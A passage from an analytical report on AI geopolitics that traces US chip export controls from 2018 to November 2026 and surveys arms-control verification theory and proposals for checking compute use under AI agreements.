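On AI summits:

5. According to the early theory, the American lead in compute should be enough to produce shared safety rules that the United States drafts, largely pays for and gets most states outside China's orbit to join. If the lead stays large for years and no such rules appear, the early theory is wrong about AI.

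6. According to the later theory, summit agreements become stronger when an American government wants to lead and weaker when it does not, even if its share of compute hardly changes. Anyone who relies on this version needs evidence of willingness from before the summit, such as money spent or costs accepted at home.

7. The two leaders build separate groups with overlapping members. States that depend heavily on one leader join its group, and swing states join both until someone makes them choose. A single body with binding safety rules, built without either leader, would count against every version of the theory.

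8. If governments do set up joint testing or incident reporting under American leadership, the arrangements survive a later loss of American interest, provided that the remaining members gain enough to pay for them. If they collapse as soon as Washington withdraws, Kindleberger was right that the rules needed a leader to last.

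## Chip export policy since 2018

When a state imposes an export control, its firms lose sales, its allies lose customers, and the target may retaliate. Controls on AI chips therefore show whether governments will give up their own gains to hold a rival back. Chips are also the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for limits on AI, so although the controls are not safety constraints themselves, their history shows whether anyone has tried that bargain.

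### From single companies to whole technologies

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Act. The Act forbids the government to charge fees for considering an export licence, which caused trouble seven years later when the government began to take a share of chip sales.

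BIS began by restricting individual companies. In 2019 it added the Chinese firm Huawei to its Entity List, which required American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. Huawei could still design chips and have them made in Taiwan, so in 2020 BIS issued a new rule to stop this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the rule covered any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, then stopped taking Huawei's orders.

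The Biden administration shifted the focus of export controls from companies to technologies. On 7 October 2022 BIS barred sales to China of any chip that was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had expressed a concern with relative gains unusually plainly, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

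Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800. They were close to the originals, but their links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A second test, performance per square millimetre of chip, covered smaller but efficient designs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rule was meant to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military. Most of the rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

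| Nvidia chip | TPP, approximate | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800 and H800 | Same as the A100 and H100, with slower links | Allowed at first, barred from autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Barred in April 2025, allowed by August 2025 for 15% of revenue |
| H200 | 15,800, with faster memory than the H100 | Announced in December 2025 for a 25% cut, case-by-case licences from 15 January 2026 |

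Balance-of-power realists predicted this kind of denial, and the United States gave up sales in one of its largest markets to pursue it. But the denial was incomplete. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS never listed CXMT, the company leading China's effort to make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that until December 2024 it let one of China's top makers of chip tools buy American goods without individual licences. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly moved some research teams into it, but BIS left Honor off the list. Enforcement could also come years after a listing. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million for selling chip-design tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that BIS had listed in 2015.

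Such gaps could mean that Washington cared less about the lead than Sullivan's speech suggested, or that a small agency was trying to follow thousands of firms. The record supports the second explanation, since BIS tightened the rules nearly every year from 2018 to 2024 and usually closed the last loophole it had found. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and listed another 140 Chinese entities.

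### The Netherlands, Japan and the COCOM precedent

American controls on chipmaking tools depended on the cooperation of two allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply many other tools. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had withheld a licence to export one of those machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more equipment. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch did so for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

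Walt's version of balance-of-power theory easily explains Japan's choice, because Japan is close to China and feels threatened by it. The Netherlands is far from China and does not feel threatened by it, and ASML had a great deal of business to lose, so American leverage explains the Dutch choice better. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Washington had shown with Huawei that it could extend its own rules to foreign products. When BIS extended those rules to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted countries whose controls matched its own, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea was not exempted, and its memory makers came under the new controls. Allies could either write the rules themselves or have Washington write them, which is how the coercive version of hegemonic stability works.

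During the Cold War, the Western allies had a formal body for export controls, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It began work in Paris in 1950 and grew to seventeen members, mostly NATO states and Japan. It was not based on a treaty. Members agreed unanimously on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses, and each could ask the others to approve exceptions.

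COCOM held together for over forty years, but its European members kept pushing for shorter lists of restricted goods because they traded more with the Soviet bloc than the Americans did. During the Korean War, the members set stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 over American objections, and others followed. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents were unwilling to use it against allies. In 1982, Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and he backed down within months.

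In the worst breach, which came to light in 1987, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union milling machines and control systems for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished Toshiba by banning it from selling to the US government. The two companies made the profit, but the whole alliance became less secure, so each member had a reason to hope that others would enforce the controls.

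COCOM's members disagreed about how much to sell to a bloc that bought little from them, whereas China is among the largest customers for the restricted tools and chips, so the temptation to sell is greater today. However, Washington also has stronger means of coercion now. Reagan's extraterritorial order failed in 1982, but foreign chipmakers obeyed the one on Huawei in 2020 because no factory could make advanced chips without American software and tools. COCOM closed in 1994, and the looser body that replaced it includes Russia and decides by consensus, so it cannot be used against China. Controls now depend on bilateral understandings with the United States, which leave gaps. In November 2026 senators were still promoting a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions.

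### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese firms could also obtain chips through third countries or rent them there. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control the whole world chip market with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January. The framework also added the first export control on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. This control covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

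The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen partners could buy chips freely, while China, Russia, North Korea and other states under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world fell in the middle tier and faced limits on total computing power. For ordinary licences the limit was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years, though approved data centres could exceed it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an approval that let trusted American and allied companies build data centres abroad under a single authorisation. But such a company could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

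The AI Diffusion Rule was the most hegemonic chip export measure since 2018. The leading state proposed to ration a vital good worldwide and decide country by country who could buy it. Buyers in the middle tier had to accept security conditions, while the leader kept frontier AI at home and among close allies. The rule lasted four months. Nvidia attacked it, and partner governments resented being placed in the middle tier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officers on 13 May 2025 not to enforce it. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May.

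The early version of hegemonic stability theory, based on capacity, explains the failure poorly, because the American share of compute was rising while Washington abandoned its own order. The later version, which adds willingness, explains it better, because a new government with different views had taken over. The complaints of allies also fit Snidal's coercive hegemon, whose followers comply only as long as they must. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered something closer to a reward, promising to export American hardware, models and standards to countries that joined "America's AI alliance". The administration backed this offer with a threat, as BIS had warned in May that using Huawei's Ascend chips would break American export rules.

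### Selling the H20 and the H200

Policy towards China then changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall below the 2023 export limits. It had about a seventh of the H100's processing performance, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed this decision, and by August BIS had approved the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

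The distribution of compute did not change between April and August, but the two governments were negotiating over tariffs, and China had begun to withhold licences for rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS lifted its new controls on chip-design software in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets. Some former officials objected that earlier governments had refused to trade national security decisions for commercial concessions. The H20 sale fits balance-of-power realists' prediction that old technology would be sold for money. The bargain over design software is harder for them to explain, because those tools help China make its own chips.

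The H200 was a much bigger step. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The chip has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The rule that carried out the decision, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously started from the assumption that it would refuse such licences. It now considers them case by case for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory speed, provided that the exporter certifies several things:

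- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and the sales will not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will confirm that the chips perform as described.

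A state sensitive to relative gains would want the 50% cap on H200 sales to China, because it ties China's supply to a larger American one. The cap is looser than it looks, however, because the rule sets no yearly quota and the chip had already been on sale in the United States for more than a year, so a seller that had shipped a million H200s at home could send 500,000 to China.

Collecting the money was legally difficult because the Act of 2018 bans fees in connection with licences and the US Constitution bans taxes on exports. The government therefore required the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to come to the United States for testing, and charged a 25% tariff when they entered. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and many other domestic uses, and in practice it may fall only on chips bound for China. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether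 this arrangement avoids either ban. It also doubts that anyone able to sue would want to, since a chipmaker could lose its licences if it won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in the agency's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This argument has a respectable theoretical basis in the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a state gains power over a trading partner that cannot easily do without its goods. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, Washington can threaten to cut them off later, and Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve.

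Still, the H200 decision comes close to the case that would count against balance-of-power realism, because the United States let its rival buy nearly the best chips, for revenue, while that rival was catching up on test scores. The revenue was small. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, which would yield about $600 million even if the tariff applied to the full price. Hirschman's argument is a better defence, but it works only if the buyer is willing to become dependent. Waltz's point that states avoid depending on others for anything vital implies that China would refuse, and an American government that reasoned like a realist should have expected this.

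### Beijing's refusal to buy

Nvidia's H200 sales to China took most of a year to begin. On 24 February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that the company had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-July Washington had licensed more buyers, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible.

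CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported in early November that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s lay idle in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland, although Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were short of chips. Mark's *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (2026) traces the 600,000 figure to a Reuters report of 5 November. American law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the export was complete on the American side, and Chinese customs officers were blocking the chips.

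On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the approved chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales up to then at $2.4 billion. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) adds that sales fell in the latest quarter and that Nvidia left China out of its next forecast. The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong had not yet been paid for, or the reported number of chips is too high.

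If the number is roughly right, Beijing has turned down a lot of computing power. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have legally added nearly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in through 2025. Huawei produces far too little to fill the gap soon.

China had behaved the same way with the H20. After Washington allowed its sale, Chinese regulators raised security concerns and discouraged firms from ordering it. They effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, and in September 2025 they announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust terms from 2020. Oddly, those terms oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese negotiators were reportedly pressing for easier access to high-bandwidth memory. They wanted parts for building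 Chinese chips more than they wanted finished American ones. China's effort to build its own chips is older than the American controls. In 2014 it published a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030.

Beijing may instead have been holding out for a better offer. The Congressional Research Service raised that possibility for the H20 in 2025, when Nvidia was preparing stronger models. The H200 makes it less likely, because China was offered chips nearly seven times as good and still kept most of them out. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had concluded early in 2026 that the offer was not changing China's drive for home-made chips. It noted that Beijing could let in some foreign chips while requiring buyers to take domestic ones too, which would be consistent with the $2.4 billion that did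 get through.

China's refusal of foreign chips is the strongest evidence for balance-of-power realism in the history of chip export policy. The government gave up a large immediate gain, at the expense of its own leading companies, to avoid depending on its rival. But the theory also predicted that China would stockpile foreign chips, and in this case the government left them in warehouses. Chinese firms have acted more as the theory predicted, by smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

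### Rare earths and the truce

China expanded its export controls as the United States tightened its own. In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced new controls on memory chips, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so the requirement gave it leverage over American factories, much as Nvidia's chips were supposed to give Washington leverage over Chinese laboratories.

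The sharpest exchange came in autumn 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its lists, which brought in many subsidiaries at once. Ten days later, China announced much wider rare-earth controls that also covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each side put its measure on hold. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

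Security-dilemma theorists predicted this pattern. Each government described its own rule as protection and the other's as an attack, and the broadest American measure drew the broadest Chinese reply. The United States ended up less secure because it had exposed a weakness in its own arms industry. The evidence is imperfect, since tariffs and port fees were also rising and Beijing may have prepared its system long before. Even so, the two rivals agreed to stop escalating. Published rules suit such a deal unusually well because each government can see at once whether the other has broken it and can restore its own rule the same day, so cheating gains almost nothing.

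### Companies and Congress

Chipmakers, Nvidia most of all, have lobbied hard against the controls. Nvidia's co-founder and long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that American firms should not give up the Chinese market, and in April 2026 called doing so "a disservice to our country". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the H200 arrangement as a deal that Huang and Trump brokered. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress dropped it from the annual defence law in December 2025, within days of the H200 announcement, though the January rule later called for exporters to certify much the same thing.

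Other companies favored tighter export limits. Microsoft, a major chip buyer, supported the GAIN AI Act, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both companies had commercial as well as strategic reasons, since the act would have given Microsoft priority in buying chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

Congress has been more consistent than the White House. H.R. 6875 would forbid licences for certain chips unless both houses voted to approve them. The House has passed another bill, from the New York Republican Michael Lawler, that would bring remote access under export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also lists Senate proposals to track chips after sale. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, holds that the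 best American chips are "simply not for sale" to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His position is at odds with the H200 licences of his own party's president. American policy has moved between two positions, and neither the balance of compute nor the gap between models explains which one prevailed at a given time.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

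For years the easiest way around the controls was to rent access to the chips. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over the internet was not an export. As a result, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could lawfully ship to China.

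A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company with links to data centres in Malaysia, led to a new export rule in November 2026. American officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia and a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

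The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim final rule on remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

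Its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. That is the computing power of about 760 H200 chips, while a leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Linked sites that act as one count together, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers later also needs a licence. Services that recommend products or videos are exempt, so much of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and social media companies is unaffected.

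The other provision adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule treats as more likely than most countries to pass the chips on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their imports.

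The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter piece *Commerce Just Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule*, celebrates the repeal as deregulation that removes quotas from more than 120 countries and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster instead sees the document as another step in an uneven tightening since 2022. The new rule is plainly tighter for China, but it changes little in practice for most other countries because BIS never enforced the quotas.

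The substance of the rule fits balance-of-power realism. Rhodium Group projected that much stricter enforcement could almost double the American lead in compute in 2027, and renting was one of the main ways around the controls. The timing fits less well. China's models were not catching up in November 2026, when analysts were discussing a wider gap, and the pressure for the rule came from a corporate scandal and the prospect of hearings in Congress. The rule also cost the United States little, because exempt American firms can still build in Southeast Asia while local operators lose Chinese customers. The United States set the rules and directed business to its own companies, as a leader does in Snidal's coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, and it can expect followers to look for other suppliers when they can find them.

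Beijing treated the rule as an attack. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November. The same day, Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments to China and set up a board committee on national security and trade. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

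### Chips in exchange for safety

Washington has attached many conditions to chip sales, but none of the published ones for China concerns AI safety. The laboratory test for the H200 checks that the chip is no more powerful than its seller declared. Customer screening is meant to keep chips from the Chinese military and other barred users. In the H20 deal, Washington asked for money. A buyer could meet every condition and still train any model it liked, without testing it, and keep its failures secret. In the 2025 truce, the United States and China each eased some trade restrictions in return for the other doing the same.

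Conditions on third countries went a little further. The Diffusion Rule required protected buildings, vetted staff and strong computer security. It also controlled the weights of private models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level then at or beyond the frontier. These measures might have kept dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but they did not limit how anyone built or used them. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest systems to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, and also asked for security and reporting.

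The closest thing to a safety commitment came from a deal between companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI firm that had promised to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers. The two companies signed a binding agreement covering security and the responsible development of AI, and gave assurances to both governments. The United States later granted licences for Microsoft's chips in the Emirates. The deal shows that a buyer without alternatives will accept such terms. But the promises bound only the two companies, and Washington's main concern was to keep the chips away from China.

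The hegemonic prediction that the United States would use chips to spread safety rules has mostly failed. The conditions on chip exports served to hold China back, which supports the balance-of-power reading of them. Washington could have chosen differently, as it did in the 1950s when it offered reactors and fuel to states that accepted inspection. The security-dilemma prediction that Washington would come to offer easier controls in exchange for limits binding both sides has not come true either. Officials have been willing to ease controls in exchange for magnets and revenue, but they have not bargained for safety.

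Someone would also have to check whether Chinese laboratories complied with any condition on how they train or test their models. IST warned that even the modest conditions on the H200 would be hard to audit once the chips were inside China.

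## Checking a rival's promises without exposing secrets

In a trust dilemma, a state that learns of cheating early can start racing again before it has lost much, so it can risk holding back even if it only partly trusts its rival. The security-dilemma case for restraint therefore depends on verification, meaning each side's ways of checking that the other keeps its promises. Foreign inspectors could catch most cheating if governments let them go anywhere, but governments rarely do, because the inspectors would learn much more than whether the state was cheating.

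### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two rivals that arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, yet they seldom agree to limit their arms. A state that means to keep a deal can prove it by opening its bases and factories, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is that this openness may also reveal information that helps the rival win a war or an arms race.

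In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. With a small discount on future gains left out, the first state stays honest if

(a + d(1 − a)) × S ≥ a × G − c

Here a is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves by avoiding a race or a war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for honesty. G is what the first state would gain from the new weapons, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance that the watcher finds out, multiplied by the reward the cheat would then lose. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

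Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and c is 1. The watcher needs to detect about 17% of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and about 44% if the chance is 20%. A limit on AI would need very close monitoring if a short secret training run could produce a large advantage, because both a and G would be high.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A deal also has to meet a security requirement, which sets a maximum on transparency. If inspections reveal too much, the watcher does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Suppose the watcher needs at least a 44% chance of detecting cheating, and the other state can safely allow inspections that provide up to a 60% chance. Any arrangement that gives a chance between 44% and 60% will work. If inspections reveal more secrets, so that the safe maximum is only 30%, no arrangement can meet both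 requirements.

The model also implies that two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing useful except whether a side was cheating. The inspecting side would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than without a deal. Mistrust alone therefore does not prevent arms control, but it does when the thing to be inspected is close to other secrets.

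Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide, though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The office that guarded the programmes' secrets also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspections thorough enough to show that the programmes had stopped would also have helped his enemies overthrow him.

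The trade-off also explains why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no counterpart on land or in the air. Battleships took years to build in open docks, so spies could check whether states kept to the limits. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspectors, and Britain refused them, partly because it feared that France would see the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop relying on British help against Germany.

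Agreements also depend on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the design of inspections matters. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make a deal between adversaries possible. Politics can also end inspections that work. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, its last big nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine.

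### Missile silos and germ laboratories

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Washington wanted inspectors, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,600 on the Soviet side. The agreement relied on satellite photographs of the silos instead of inspectors, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

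Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman used in their argument about superintelligence, give more weight to differences between military and civilian rockets. By the late 1960s, missiles were going into silos while space rockets still stood on well-known launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both explanations are plausible, since clear photographs help only if analysts can identify what they show.

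SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their totals grew by thousands over the following decade. The agreement worked as written, but the race shifted to warheads, which satellites could not count.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments also signed in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it under the cover of a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected other governments' draft for adding inspections. It argued that the inspectors would miss cheats and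 would still expose American biodefence work and company secrets, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms means that the draft met neither requirement.

Vaynman and Volpe describe two obstacles to arms control. A technology's military and civilian uses may look alike, and the technology may be so widely used that inspecting it would reveal many unrelated secrets. In their study of 24 technologies since the sixteenth century, arms control was hardest when both obstacles were present. These obstacles help explain why biological weapons were so much harder to control than missile silos.

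"Dual Use Deception", a 2023 paper by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, identifies five technologies whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and whose inspection would expose other military secrets: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but states accepted nuclear inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

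Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group of technologies for arms control, because any differences between its military and civilian systems lie deep in the code. They suggest that governments may do better to regulate how states use such technologies than which ones they possess, even though violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

This is a serious warning, but AI is not among their 24 cases. They left out technologies that only support other weapons, so their forecast for AI extrapolates from their theory, not their data. Five cases are also a small sample, and one of them is motor vehicles, which hardly any government has ever wanted to ban. The forecast fits AI as a whole better than it fits frontier model training, which takes place in a few very large, expensive buildings. Like nuclear plants, these buildings are easy to find, but it is hard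 to learn what goes on inside them.

Negotiators have sometimes widened the middle range by designing better inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles that would let it inspect any Soviet missile site at any time. American officials then realised that they could not accept the same inspections, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and secret factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. The Americans devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the design of the permitted missiles.

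Designers of AI verification hope to do something similar, with devices that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. They face a danger that missile inspections did not pose, because an inspector could leave with the model itself by copying its weights.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

A government may want its enemy's weapons to be safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

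The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such transfers in 2024 and found that more complicated technology is generally harder to share safely. The early locks were so simple that American officials could explain them without revealing anything important about warheads. Engineers later built the locks deep into the weapon, and sharing those would have required long, close contact between weapons experts. In the 1990s the United States declined to share lock technology with China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI. Experts who already know each other can cooperate more easily when a need arises, and Washington may be safer discussing risk management and incident reports than technical methods that could also improve Chinese models.

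American and Chinese nuclear experts have less contact than they used to. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts areas of joint work by four risks. The work could advance the most capable AI in general, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in shared software.

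| Area of joint work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Common protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

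Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research includes ways to prove how much compute a training run used, and these methods do little to improve any model. The main danger is that a backdoor in the verification tools would let one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this risk by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare methods.

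Evaluation is riskier because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A tester who shares such techniques helps the rival improve its own models.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not weigh the benefits of each kind of work. Protocols score best partly because they require so little of anyone. Verification research looks more valuable, since rivals could do it now, before either has agreed to any limit. But designing a monitoring device together is much safer than letting the other side install one in a working data centre.

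### Proposals for checking compute and training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for such monitoring. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would include frontier training and leave smaller users alone. An inspecting state would have to establish that its rival's declared work is what the rival says it is and obeys the rules, and that the rival is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The plan has six largely independent layers of checks, so a state that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

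| Layer | How it would work | What it could expose | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
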